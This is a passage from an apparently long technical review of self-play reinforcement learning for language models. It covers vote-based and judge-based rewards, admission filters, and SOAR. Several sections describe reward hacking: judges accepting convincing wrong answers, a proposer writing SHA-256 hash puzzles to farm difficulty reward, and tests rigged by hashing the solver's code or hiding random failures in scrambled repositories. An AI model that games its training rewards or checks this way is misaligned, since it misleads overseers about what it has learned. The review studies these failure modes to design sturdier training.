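Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, s_e equals s_g, β is zero and ρ_g is 0.022, a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), a batch of 256 questions produces an update about 12 degrees off course, and a batch ten times larger reduces that to 4 degrees. If ρ_e is 0.045, the update is 24 degrees off course, and the larger batch reduces that only to 23 degrees.

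On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the errors behaved like unrelated errors. After a correction for sampling noise, the cosine between the vote update and the true update was between 0.997 and 1.013, which is within the margin of error of 1. Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the true rewards. Flipping 20% at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct lowered it to 0.29. At 31%, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

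Rahman and colleagues found a related tolerance for wrong answers over longer training. They replaced the true answers to some questions with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted, but Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse when 50% were corrupted.

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps of 256 questions. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After training with majority votes as labels, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. None of these problems was a training target in that run, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions. Training with true answers still worked better, raising majority accuracy on all of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared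 with 77.2% for votes.

The paper limits its conclusion to models whose errors are rare and specific to individual questions. It recommends fresh, varied questions and votes from the current model, since votes from the frozen starting model produced much less of the correct update. It predicts that voting will fail where many questions lead to the same misconception, or where training returns to the same questions until their errors build up. Over nine consecutive steps, errors already built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

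These findings are compatible with the collapses. Answering 0 to every question is an extreme case of a shared error. The 20-step run covered 5,120 questions, fewer than Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen when it peaked on DAPO. The variety of tokens in that run's output began to rise sharply after step 15. In self-play, the proposer also determines how varied the questions are. If it keeps writing one kind of question that misleads the solver in one way, the errors will share a direction, and increasing the batch size won't remove them. Wilson and colleagues didn't test this because they used existing mathematics problems.

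### Formal proof as the source of reward

With a proof checker, the reward does not depend on the solver's own judgment of what is correct. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus, which checks Rust programs against a formal specification of which inputs a function may receive and what must be true of its output. The proposer writes the specification, and the solver writes the program and the hints Verus needs to prove it correct. A program that Verus accepts meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas unit tests cover only selected inputs.

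The guarantee covers only the programs Verus accepts, because Verus can fail to prove a correct program. GRPO would give such a program a negative advantage and make the model less likely to produce it. Instead of using GRPO, Wilf and colleagues sample ten attempts per problem, keep at most one that Verus accepts, and fine-tune the original model on the programs they keep. The proposer's parameters never change. Its prompt contains twelve existing problems, labeled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's current pass rate, and a request for a new problem at a given difficulty.

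The loop started from 274 specifications that originally came from human-written problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct solved in one attempt, averaged over five training runs. The first column gives results on the starting set, so only the other two test the model on new problems.

| Training data | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting problems, proved solutions | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
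| With self-written problems, all solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| With self-written problems, proved solutions | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |

The self-written problems added nothing without the check on solutions, but more than doubled the score on MBPP with it. Few experiments on self-written tasks isolate the value of a correct reward this clearly. The full method's standard errors are at most 2.3 points in these columns, far smaller than the differences.

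The other parts of the method mattered less. Removing the difficulty labels from the proposer's prompt lowered the average score by 5.6%, and using the same example problems throughout lowered it by 10.6%. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely. Problems intended to be easy had an average pass rate of 0.55, and those intended to be hard had 0.36. However, dividing 1,000 new problems over five rounds instead of one roughly doubled the result on the starting set, from 21.0% to 42.3%.

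Wilf and colleagues also filtered out malformed specifications, which made up 52.3% of the distinct ones. This saved computing time but could not affect what the solver learned, since no program can pass a malformed specification. Neither check tests whether a valid specification is worth solving. For example, a specification that requires only a sorted output would accept a program that always returns an empty list.

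### Judges that prefer convincing mistakes

When no program or proof can check an answer, a system can ask a language model whether it is right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when that verdict becomes the training reward. The experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, which Zhou used to measure true accuracy but did not show to the judge. The solvers were Qwen3 models that had to answer without their usual reasoning, which kept their accuracy low.

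During self-play, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20% across three random seeds. By the end, at least 79% of the accepted answers must have been wrong. The judge was already far too lenient before training, and training made the solver better at exploiting that.

Judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 14 billion parameters, also accepted the wrong answers, so the mistakes were not specific to one judge. A panel that required approval from all three families still accepted 55% of them. Telling the judge to recompute the answer, using stronger judges and training directly against the panel all failed to fix this. Zhou's proposed remedy, a "de-anchored" reward, kept the share of wrong answers accepted at zero during self-play.

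The judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, so its acceptance rate can exceed the solver's true accuracy by at most 1 minus that accuracy. The limit is 0.80 at 20% accuracy, where the observed gap was 0.74, and 0.05 at 95% accuracy. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks that the solver usually gets wrong, and rewarding the proposer for difficulty favors more of these tasks.

### Survive or Collapse: seven runs on two tasks

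The experiments so far vary the reward on questions that someone has already chosen. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward and the admission filter separately within a self-play loop. Qwen3-4B-Base acted as both proposer and solver and trained with GRPO for up to 700 steps. On the Python task, the solver had to predict a program's output, as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks.

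The strict filter admitted a program only if it ran twice with the same output, a check that Absolute Zero and EvoEnv also use. With the filter off, the system admitted every proposal it could parse.

The solver's reward was either grounded (1 for matching the interpreter's output) or based on self-consistency (the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer). The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's pass rate over eight attempts. With a grounded proposer, an attempt passed if its answer matched the interpreter's output. Otherwise, it passed if its answer matched the output the proposer had claimed.

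Python programs can have unpredictable outputs, and the model had already seen a lot of Python. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a matching task in a small artificial language. The language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, ADD(x, MUL(y, 2)) gives 11 when x = 3 and y = 4. Every valid expression has exactly one output, a whole number.

The table gives the final accuracy of the seven configurations. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the twin.

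| Filter | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Interpreter | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Strict | Interpreter | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Strict | Own claim | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
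| Off | Own claim | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, all three runs with the filter learned and all four without it collapsed. The same split appeared on two other kinds of test, predicting inputs and writing code. With the filter on, a solver that never received a correct answer performed nearly as well as one that did.

Wilson and colleagues' analysis suggests that this may happen because mistakes in tracing clean programs probably differ from one program to the next and cancel out, while all the programs share the steps of correct tracing. Pu and colleagues didn't measure this.

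### Two routes to collapse and a faster one

Without the filter, the solvers with a self-consistency reward collapsed just as those trained on votes alone did. Within about 200 steps, their reward exceeded their true accuracy by nearly 1. The attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. Ambiguous tasks don't correct this, because agreement on a made-up answer earns as much reward as any other agreement.

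The solvers with a grounded reward failed for a different reason. The proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimal numbers, or on a random setting that changes from run to run. For example, a program that turns a set of words into a list may return the words in a different order each time. The interpreter's output is real, but no reasoning can predict it. An uninformative reward alone would have left accuracy near 0.14, so the updates must also have lowered it. GRPO does this by reinforcing lucky guesses, as in the coin-toss example.

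The twin task separates the two routes because its interpreter can't produce ambiguous outputs. On this task, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter. The self-consistency solvers still fell well below theirs, so their collapse doesn't depend on ambiguous programs.

Among the unfiltered Python runs with a self-consistency solver, the one with a grounded proposer unexpectedly collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that access to the true outputs leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts agree easily. Because the solver is rewarded only for agreement and never corrected against the true outputs, it settles on a shared answer sooner, whether or not the answer is right. With the filter on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67.

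The evidence for this paradox is thin. Both runs ended near zero, so it rests on a difference in their speed. On the twin, the run with the grounded proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. The comparison does show that grounding the proposer's reward can't substitute for grounding the solver's.

### How much the filter can leak

Pu and colleagues next tested a filter that still admitted every valid task but also let through, with probability ε (the leak rate), each task that failed the check. They trained the configuration that had no grounded rewards at seven leak rates from 0 to 1.

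At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python validation tasks barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20% but only 0.004 at 40%. A broader average over several kinds of test was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and fell below that value only at 70%. Anyone monitoring only the broader average would have missed the collapse in validation accuracy, whereas the gap on the training tasks was a warning sign at a much lower leak rate.

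These thresholds may not carry over to other systems, because the share of bad tasks in the pool depends on how many proposals fail the check as well as on the leak rate. If half of all proposals fail, a 5% leak rate makes about 5% of the admitted tasks bad, and a 40% leak rate makes 29% of them bad. If nine in ten fail, those shares rise to 31% and 78%. A proposer that learns to write more failing tasks therefore raises the share of bad tasks even if the leak rate stays the same.

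A strict start didn't protect the model from a later leak. After 150 steps without leakage, Pu and colleagues raised the rate to 5%. Accuracy at step 450 was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the run that stayed strict, and at step 500 it was 0.481 against 0.686. This is odd, because the run with a 5% leak from the start ended at about 0.67. Either a late leak does more harm than an early one, or results vary a lot between runs. The paper gives only one result for each setting, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

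### Whether the filter matters more than the reward

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The Python results fit both claims, but other evidence limits how far each one holds.

The twin task contradicts the second half of the claim if "filter" means an explicit check. Without one, the grounded solvers scored 0.50 and 0.58 and the self-consistency solvers 0.38 and 0.18, so there the reward decided which runs collapsed. Pu and colleagues explain that a deterministic interpreter acts as a built-in filter. That is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The claim becomes that a grounded solver needs tasks with a single correct answer, which either a filter or the design of the language can provide. The twin scores also have a standard error of about 0.04, because they come from 150 test items, so the unfiltered run at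 0.58 is hard to tell apart from the filtered runs at 0.60 to 0.63.

The first half of the claim conflicts with the results on human-written questions. The DAPO problems that Shafayat and colleagues used already had definite answers. Rahman and colleagues used the true answers to keep only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. In both studies, training with a self-consistency reward still ended in collapse.

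Pu and colleagues' filtered runs may have avoided this for other reasons. Their penalty for drifting from the starting model was ten times as strong as in those two studies, and their solver trained on only 5,600 questions, eight in each of 700 steps. Even these runs eventually stopped improving, as other long training runs have. *Propose, Solve, Verify* also provides evidence against relying on the filter alone, since valid specifications brought no benefit until the system checked the solutions as well.

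The filter in these experiments also provides ground truth, because it runs the code. Even the configuration without grounded rewards relies on the interpreter to remove tasks with no stable answer. Running a Python program twice shows whether its output is stable. There is no comparable test for a question in ordinary language, because asking a model twice shows only whether its answers are consistent.

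Finally, Pu and colleagues' experiments cover one 4B model and two narrow output-prediction tasks. All four unfiltered runs on each task also used the same formula for the proposer's reward, 1 minus the pass rate. This formula gives the maximum reward for a task that no attempt solves, whereas Absolute Zero gives zero. Without a filter, a program with an unpredictable output is therefore among the highest-reward tasks the proposer can write. The experiments don't show whether a different reward for the proposer would have prevented the collapse.

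## How a task writer can exploit a reward for difficulty

Running a program twice usually exposes a coin toss, because the two outputs often differ. But a proposer can get the same effect on training from a program whose output never changes:

```python
def f(text):
    digest = hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
    return int(digest, 16) % 2
```

SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, turns any text into a 256-bit number that looks random, and changing one letter of the text changes about half the bits. The program returns 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd. The proposer picks a string, the interpreter computes the answer almost instantly, and a solver without an interpreter has to predict it.

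Working out the answer for a short string takes roughly 2,300 operations on 32-bit numbers, and one mistake scrambles the result. A limit of 16,000 tokens leaves about seven tokens per operation, too few to write out the numbers involved, so the solver can only guess, and it passes about half the time. The task runs without errors and has a single correct answer. Like the coin toss, it almost always produces a group of attempts in which some pass and some fail.

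*Explorer-Zero* rewards its proposer for difficulty with 1 − |2s − 1|, where s is the measured pass rate. With eight attempts, the hash question earns an average of 0.73, the highest any task can earn. The average is below 1 because s varies by chance. The proposer can then change the string and collect the reward again, since knowing the answer for one string doesn't help the solver with the next.

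This works only while the solver's guesses vary. If the solver always answered 0, all eight attempts at a string would pass or all would fail, and the proposer would earn nothing. But every mix of guesses passes half the time on average, so the solver gains nothing by settling on one answer and could only drift there by chance.

### Hitting any target pass rate

Aiming for a pass rate other than 50% doesn't solve the problem. If the program returns the remainder after dividing the hash by 4, a guess passes 25% of the time. Under Absolute Zero's rule, this task earns 0.65 on average, which is almost exactly the highest average possible with eight attempts.

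The proposer can also reach rates that aren't simple fractions. It chooses a text t and asks for any number x such that

$$\frac{H(t + x)}{2^{256}} < p$$

where H is the hash and t + x is the text with the number attached. About a share p of all numbers satisfy the condition, and the solver has no way to tell which ones. Different guesses therefore pass at a rate of about p, whatever value the reward favors.

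*Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) discusses a related exploit. In its game, one model, Alice, receives a program and writes a variant that behaves differently on at least one input. She has to supply such an input, so the task can't be impossible. A second model, Bob, then has to find an input on which the two programs behave differently. Alice could pick an input, store its hash in the variant, and make the variant behave differently only when an input's hash matches the stored one. Bob would almost never find such an input.

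Miceli Barone and colleagues suggest asking Alice for less than the maximum difficulty, so that puzzles Bob never solves no longer meet the target. However, if the variant differs whenever the hash is divisible by 4, 25% of Bob's guesses will be separating inputs, and he will still learn nothing about programs.

### Planting bugs in real code: Self-play SWE-RL

A proposer has far more freedom in a software repository than in a short Python puzzle. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, first released in December 2025, in which one 32B model plants bugs in real code and learns to repair them. The model receives repositories with their dependencies installed, but no bug descriptions or instructions for running the tests.

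As the proposer, the model explores a repository with a command line and an editor. It submits five files:

- a patch that introduces the bug
- a patch that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it
- a list of the relevant test files
- a script that runs the tests
- a parser that turns the output into a list of passed and failed tests.

The solver receives the buggy code and the reversed weakening patch, which shows what the repaired program must do. Its reward is 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

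Before accepting a bug, the system checks that the tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail with the bug in place, and that the weakening patch hides some of the failures. It also restores each changed file in turn and rejects the bug if restoring any one of them fixes nothing, since that file was irrelevant. To prevent shortcuts, the system deletes the repository's history, where the solver could look up the original code, and restores the original test files before grading. Failed repairs become new, "higher-order" bugs for one more round.

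If s is the share of attempts that fix the bug, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -\alpha & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - (1+\alpha)s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with α = 0.8. A bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts earns 0.775, one that it fixes four times earns 0.1, and one that it fixes five times costs 0.125. For valid bugs, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so it favors the same pass rates.

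After 150 training steps, the model had gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points on the 731 harder problems of SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outscored a model that trained on the same repositories with human-written issue descriptions and tests. Its skill carried over to benchmark problems described in ordinary language, although the self-play tasks had no such descriptions. Both gains are well above the evaluation noise, which Wei and colleagues put at about 2% on SWE-bench Verified.

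The difficulty reward contributed little to this. Wei and colleagues got almost as good results when they rewarded the proposer only for passing the checks. They suggest that a single noisy pass rate gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard. The proposer's instructions had a clearer effect. A plain request to introduce a bug led to one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and gave the worst results. Asking the model to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing that with reverting past changes worked best.

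*CompassPlay* also found a small effect when it trained a 7B coder model on Absolute Zero's tasks. With the difficulty reward, the model averaged 56.9% on coding and 47.7% on mathematics, compared with 55.0% and 48.0% when trained only on the solver's objective. (The figures with the reward are means of three runs, and the others come from one run.) SPICE's score fell 4.2 points after a change of reward formula, so the proposer's reward can matter more in other settings. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) offers one explanation for weak results in software. Many bugs are hard for irrelevant reasons, such as requiring specialist knowledge that the training data lack.

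### How a sufficiently capable proposer wins

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable proposer can get the best possible reward while the solver learns nothing useful. Self-play between the two would then differ from chess, where each side improves by finding the other's weaknesses, so more self-play should lead to better play.

Wei and colleagues begin by arguing that the proposer should aim for a pass rate of around 0.2. Aiming close to zero is risky because a task that all eight attempts fail carries a penalty of 0.8. Their reward is a rescaled version of Absolute Zero's, so its average peaks at the same true pass rate, about 0.26, where the proposer receives 0.37 on average.

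The proposer then needs a task that the solver passes at that rate, whatever the solver does. Wei and colleagues describe a series of such tasks, each of which gets around a further restriction:

1. If the proposer can write the tests, it writes one that passes at random with the desired probability.
2. If tests must give repeatable results, it replaces the random number with one calculated from a hash of the solver's code. The same repair then always gets the same verdict, but two different repairs get unrelated ones.
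3. If the original program must pass, the test makes an exception for code whose hash matches the original's.
4. If the proposer can't change the tests, it puts the random failure into the program itself and scrambles the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it.

Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy because it works against any solver. They qualify the term in the fourth case, where the solver could still lower the pass rate by breaking more code, although it has no incentive to.

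Their own system blocks only part of this. Restoring the original test files removes a rigged test, but the proposer also writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results, and it could put the same condition in either. If the solver can run the rigged test, it could defeat the hash version by adding meaningless comments until the test passes. At a pass rate of 0.26 per try, at least one of 20 tries would pass 99.8% of the time, and the proposer would lose its reward for a task of medium difficulty.

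The strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues note that even a superintelligent proposer might not find them if it doesn't know how its training works. In their second scenario, which requires much less, a "tunnel-vision" proposer finds one setting that controls difficulty and keeps adjusting it, so the solver practices only one narrow skill.

Their example is long multiplication. Multiplying two 8-digit numbers takes about 64 single-digit products. If the solver gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 53% of the time. If practice raises its accuracy to 99.9% per step, the proposer can switch to 26-digit numbers, and the pass rate falls back to about 51%. The proposer's reward stays high throughout, even though the solver improves only at multiplication and stops improving once it can't carry out longer calculations reliably.

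A task writer can exploit the reward on any subject by chaining tasks together. If the solver passes each of 13 independent tasks 90% of the time, it passes all 13 only 25% of the time, so the combined task looks hard even though none of its parts is. Self-Guided Self-Play, a theorem-proving system, had a similar problem with needlessly complex theorems.

### Keeping self-play shallow

The proposer can earn a high reward without helping the solver, so Wei and colleagues recommend stopping its training before its focus becomes too narrow. It can still learn to pass the checks and roughly judge difficulty, but it should draw on a large and varied collection of real repositories or documents and stay close to the behavior its instructions produce at the start.

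The third recommendation is to use self-play to improve a model's ordinary language only if the model continues to be exposed to human language. Two copies of a model that only need to understand each other can develop an efficient code that people can't follow.

The reward experiment makes this advice easier to accept, because if a proposer that ignores the pass rate produces nearly as good a solver, little is lost by keeping it from optimizing difficulty. But the paper doesn't measure how shallow self-play has to be, and a successful run of 150 steps can't show when the harmful strategies would appear. Using real repositories doesn't prevent them either, because the proposer can hide a random failure or scramble code in any repository it can edit.

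### When the solver's failure is the reward: Language Self-Play

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, apply self-play to the kind of task that Wei and colleagues warn about. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both writes instructions in ordinary language and answers them. No program can check the answers, so a reward model scores them.

The proposer earns −V(q), where V(q) is the average score of the answers to instruction q. The basic form of the game, LSP-Zero, is zero-sum. Unlike Absolute Zero's rule, this reward has no cutoff for impossible tasks, so the proposer earns the most by writing an instruction that makes every answer bad.

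The penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages the task writer from producing meaningless text, which would otherwise be an easy way to get bad answers. But in some experiments, the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even when that was clearly unhelpful.

Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score from 0 to 7, which a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to each instruction and answer. Two of the seven points depend on whether the instruction contains an identifiable task and is clear and specific. The other five concern the answer. If V_Q(q) is the average quality score, the average rewards become

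$$\text{proposer: } -V(q) + V_Q(q), \qquad \text{solver: } V(q) + V_Q(q)$$

Both roles now benefit from a sensible exchange, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Kuba and colleagues report that with this change, training could continue virtually indefinitely.

The quality score excludes nonsense more reliably than impossible requests. After 1,000 iterations, the proposer asked for instructions to build a submarine that dives to 100 meters using only a 12-liter scuba tank. The request is clear and specific, but nearly impossible. The solver answered that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times, and none of the seven criteria directly measures whether an answer is true.

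The benchmark gains were modest. Kuba and colleagues compared the trained models with the starting model on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for which GPT-4o picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. The starting model would win a third of comparisons with itself. LSP-Zero won 40.1%, the version with the quality score won 40.6%, and ordinary GRPO training on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9%. The quality score mattered more when self-play started from the GRPO-trained model, where the win rate rose to 43.1% with the score and fell to 40.0% without it. Even with the score, the win rate fell on Koala, a group of instructions typical of chatbot users. Kuba and colleagues suspect that self-play had favored orderly, structured requests.

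### Fooling a predictor of difficulty: PROPEL

Measuring a pass rate requires many attempts, and one attempt to fix a software bug can take tens of minutes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replace these attempts with a prediction that takes little compute. Their system, PROPEL, first has the solver attempt a large collection of tasks. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to recognize tasks that the solver passes in one to three of eight attempts.

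During the proposer's training, a frozen copy of the starting proposer processes each new task, and the probe turns the copy's activations into a reward. Tasks that fail a validity check receive a fixed penalty. Because the copy never changes, the proposer can influence the score only through the task it writes. The solver also stays fixed, so the main results measure how well the tasks meet the target rather than how much a solver learns from them.

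On Absolute Zero's induction tasks, with Qwen3.5-4B as the proposer and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the solver, PROPEL raised the share of proposals in the target range from 10.1% to 20.0%. Training with real solver attempts reached only 14.0% in a single run and used 53,664 attempts, while PROPEL used 22,592 to prepare its probe. Part of PROPEL's gain came from the proposer writing fewer invalid tasks. Among valid tasks alone, the share rose from 15% to 22%.

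The probe was a weak predictor from the start. Its balanced accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The proposer learned to write tasks that scored well, and sorting and ordering came to make up about 74% of its tasks. No topic had exceeded 32% before training.

Wolf and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they trained two probes and used the lower of their scores, so a task had to score well on both. In the second, they collected valid tasks that the probe had wrongly rated as useful, added examples from the overused family, and trained an auxiliary probe to reject them. The reward was the lower of the original and auxiliary scores.

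| Proposer's reward | Tasks in target range (%) | Most common topic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 10.1 | 32 |
| One probe | 20.0 | 74 |
| Lower score of two probes | 17.3 | 69 |
| Original and auxiliary probe | 15.3 | 32 |

Using two probes barely reduced the concentration on one topic. The auxiliary probe restored the original variety and kept about half of the gain. However, this result comes from one run, while the first two rows are averages of three runs. The auxiliary probe also failed when Wolf and colleagues used it alone. The proposer moved from sorting to very easy text-manipulation puzzles, and only 1.8% of its tasks were in the target range.

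PROPEL overshot its target difficulty on software bugs. In repositories that the 27B proposer had not seen during training, the share of usable bugs that fell in the target range rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, but the share that no attempt fixed rose from 18.0% to 60.8%. Each bug had at most three attempts, so some of the unfixed bugs may be hard rather than impossible. A solver with a 20% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt would fail all three about half the time.

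Training another probe on the first one's mistakes can't remove hash questions, because the first probe doesn't misjudge them by this measure. A solver that guesses among four answers passes one to three of eight attempts about 79% of the time, so the probe would be right to place such a question in the target range.

### What an admission filter can catch

A filter works best against faults that show up when the system runs a single task. The table compares the exploits by what is needed to detect them.

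| Exploit | Check that can catch it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or malformed task | Run the task and its tests | Valid code for the wrong question |
| Impossible task | Require a working solution | A solution the solver can't find |
| Random verdict | Grade the same answer repeatedly | A verdict based on a hash |
| Verdict based on the solver's code | Grade harmless rewrites of one solution | A random failure hidden in the program |
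| Hash question | Review the source code | A disguised hash function |
| Task that fools a predictor | Measure the real pass rate | A guessing task at the target rate |
| Tunnel vision | Compare tasks across the pool | One skill in many different settings |

A check for randomness must run the test enough times. If a test passes at random 26% of the time, two runs will give different results only 38% of the time, but ten runs have a 95% chance of including both a pass and a failure.

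In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the same difficulty reward as Explorer-Zero and warn that, on its own, it often leads proposers to write faulty or unsolvable tasks. Their filter requires, among other things, that the solver's majority answer match the proposer's reference answer. With eight attempts, an even-or-odd hash question would meet this requirement 36% of the time, and its average reward would fall from 0.73 to 0.23. A sound question with two possible answers and a pass rate of 70% would earn 0.39, so the hash question would no longer be the better choice. But the check protects against guessing by favoring easier tasks, so it would also reject a sound two-answer question 94% of the time if the solver's pass rate were 30%.

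Closing one loophole can also expose another. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a generator writes answers containing false claims, and a detector learns to recognize them. Under a difficulty reward, the generator learned to write answers with no false claims, which gave the detector wrong labels. Two added checks required the answers to contain real falsehoods. The generator then shifted to trivial or meaningless answers and refusals, and the system needed a further penalty.

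No check on inputs and outputs can reliably expose a hash question, because cryptographic functions are designed to produce outputs that look random to any fast test. A reviewer that reads the code may recognize SHA-256, but banning it by name wouldn't stop a proposer from writing its own scrambling function in a few lines of arithmetic.

The difference between a hash question and a useful one shows up only over time. After thousands of attempts, the solver will still get half of new even-or-odd hash questions right, whereas practice should raise its pass rate on new multiplications of the same length. The length has to stay the same because a proposer that keeps adding digits can hold the pass rate at 50% while the solver improves.

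## Rewarding the task writer for the solver's progress

Developers can choose a set of target problems outside the loop and reward the proposer for tasks that improve the solver's results on them. Hash questions earn nothing on average under this reward, because practice on them doesn't make a solver better at anything else. A reward based on the pass rate doesn't measure whether practice on a task helps with other problems.

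Progress is harder to measure than a pass rate because it is the difference in the solver's performance before and after training. A system can train the solver and measure the difference, or try to predict it from the task.

### Training on the tasks to see whether they help: SOAR

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) introduced SOAR, a method for problems that a model almost never solves, in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct attempt problems from three mathematics collections (MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench) 128 times each and kept those with no correct answer. Half became target problems and half became test problems. MATH supplied 359 targets and HARP supplied 714. They used OlympiadBench only to test whether the results carried over.

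The proposer and solver start as separate copies of the model. The proposer writes mathematics questions with answers but never sees a target problem, and the system checks only the format of what it writes. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The proposer writes 256 question–answer pairs, which the system divides into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the solver train separately on each set, for a total of 16 short training runs. Each run consists of ten updates on eight questions, so most questions come up about once.
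3. The trained copies attempt 64 target problems, which the system samples afresh at every step.
4. The system updates the proposer and returns the solver to its earlier state.

If θ stands for the solver's parameters before training, θ′ₖ for its parameters after training on set Xₖ, and Q for the sampled targets, the reward is

$$R(X_k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\theta'_k, Q) - \mathrm{Acc}(\theta, Q)$$

averaged over the four copies. Every pair in a set gets the same reward, and the update compares it with the average of the other three sets. Suppose the four sets raise accuracy by 3, 1, 0 and 0 percentage points. Their advantages are then +2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33. A useless question in the best set becomes more probable along with the useful ones, and only many further steps can separate them.

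When the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01, the system keeps one of the copies trained on the best set as the new solver, instead of returning to the original, so that the proposer has to adapt to a better solver. Sundaram and colleagues call this a promotion and collected the sets that led to one as "promotion questions". In one HARP run, the reward rose between steps 18 and 27 until it triggered a promotion. It then fell, because the improved solver had less to gain from the same kind of question, and rose again between steps 80 and 86. No run had more than four promotions.

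### What the SOAR experiments found

To test the questions, Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh copies of the model on the target problems with various extra questions. The table shows the percentage of test problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, with the standard deviation across training runs. For OlympiadBench, the promotion questions come from the HARP runs.

| Training data | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
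|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 ± 0.0 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |
| Target problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
| Added questions from a difficulty-trained proposer | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| Added promotion questions | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 | 12.0 ± 3.0 |
| Added 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |

The untrained model scores above zero on problems it had failed 128 times because, as Sundaram and colleagues explain, a run of failures doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem. If it has a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail 128 times in a row 68% of the time, and it has a 9% chance of at least one success in the next 32 attempts.

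On MATH, adding the promotion questions roughly doubled the 32-attempt score compared with training on the targets alone. The model still solved only 1.7% of these problems in a single attempt, compared with 0.5% without the added questions. Sampling four times as many attempts per target during training raised the 32-attempt score to only 12.4%, so extra attempts alone don't account for the improvement. The model trained on the promotion questions for only the first 64 steps and kept improving after it switched to the targets, which suggests that the easier questions had made some of the targets learnable.

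The promotion questions came only from runs that reached several promotions, which could make the method look better than it is. But new questions from all four trained proposers gave similar scores, 19.1% on MATH and 11.2% on HARP.

The difficulty-trained proposers used Absolute Zero's 1 − s rule. One of the three wrote questions that led to little or no progress on any of the collections, which explains the wide spread in their row. The comparison may overstate SOAR's advantage because Absolute Zero rewards each task separately, while the experimenters matched SOAR's procedure by giving every question the average difficulty reward of its set of 64.

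The ordinary problems in the last row did better than the promotion questions on MATH and OlympiadBench and about as well on HARP. A developer who already has easier problems in the right subject therefore has little reason to use SOAR to train a proposer to write them.

The trained proposer was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, but it had learned to write questions that helped another copy of the model make progress on problems the proposer could not solve.

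### Clear questions with wrong answers

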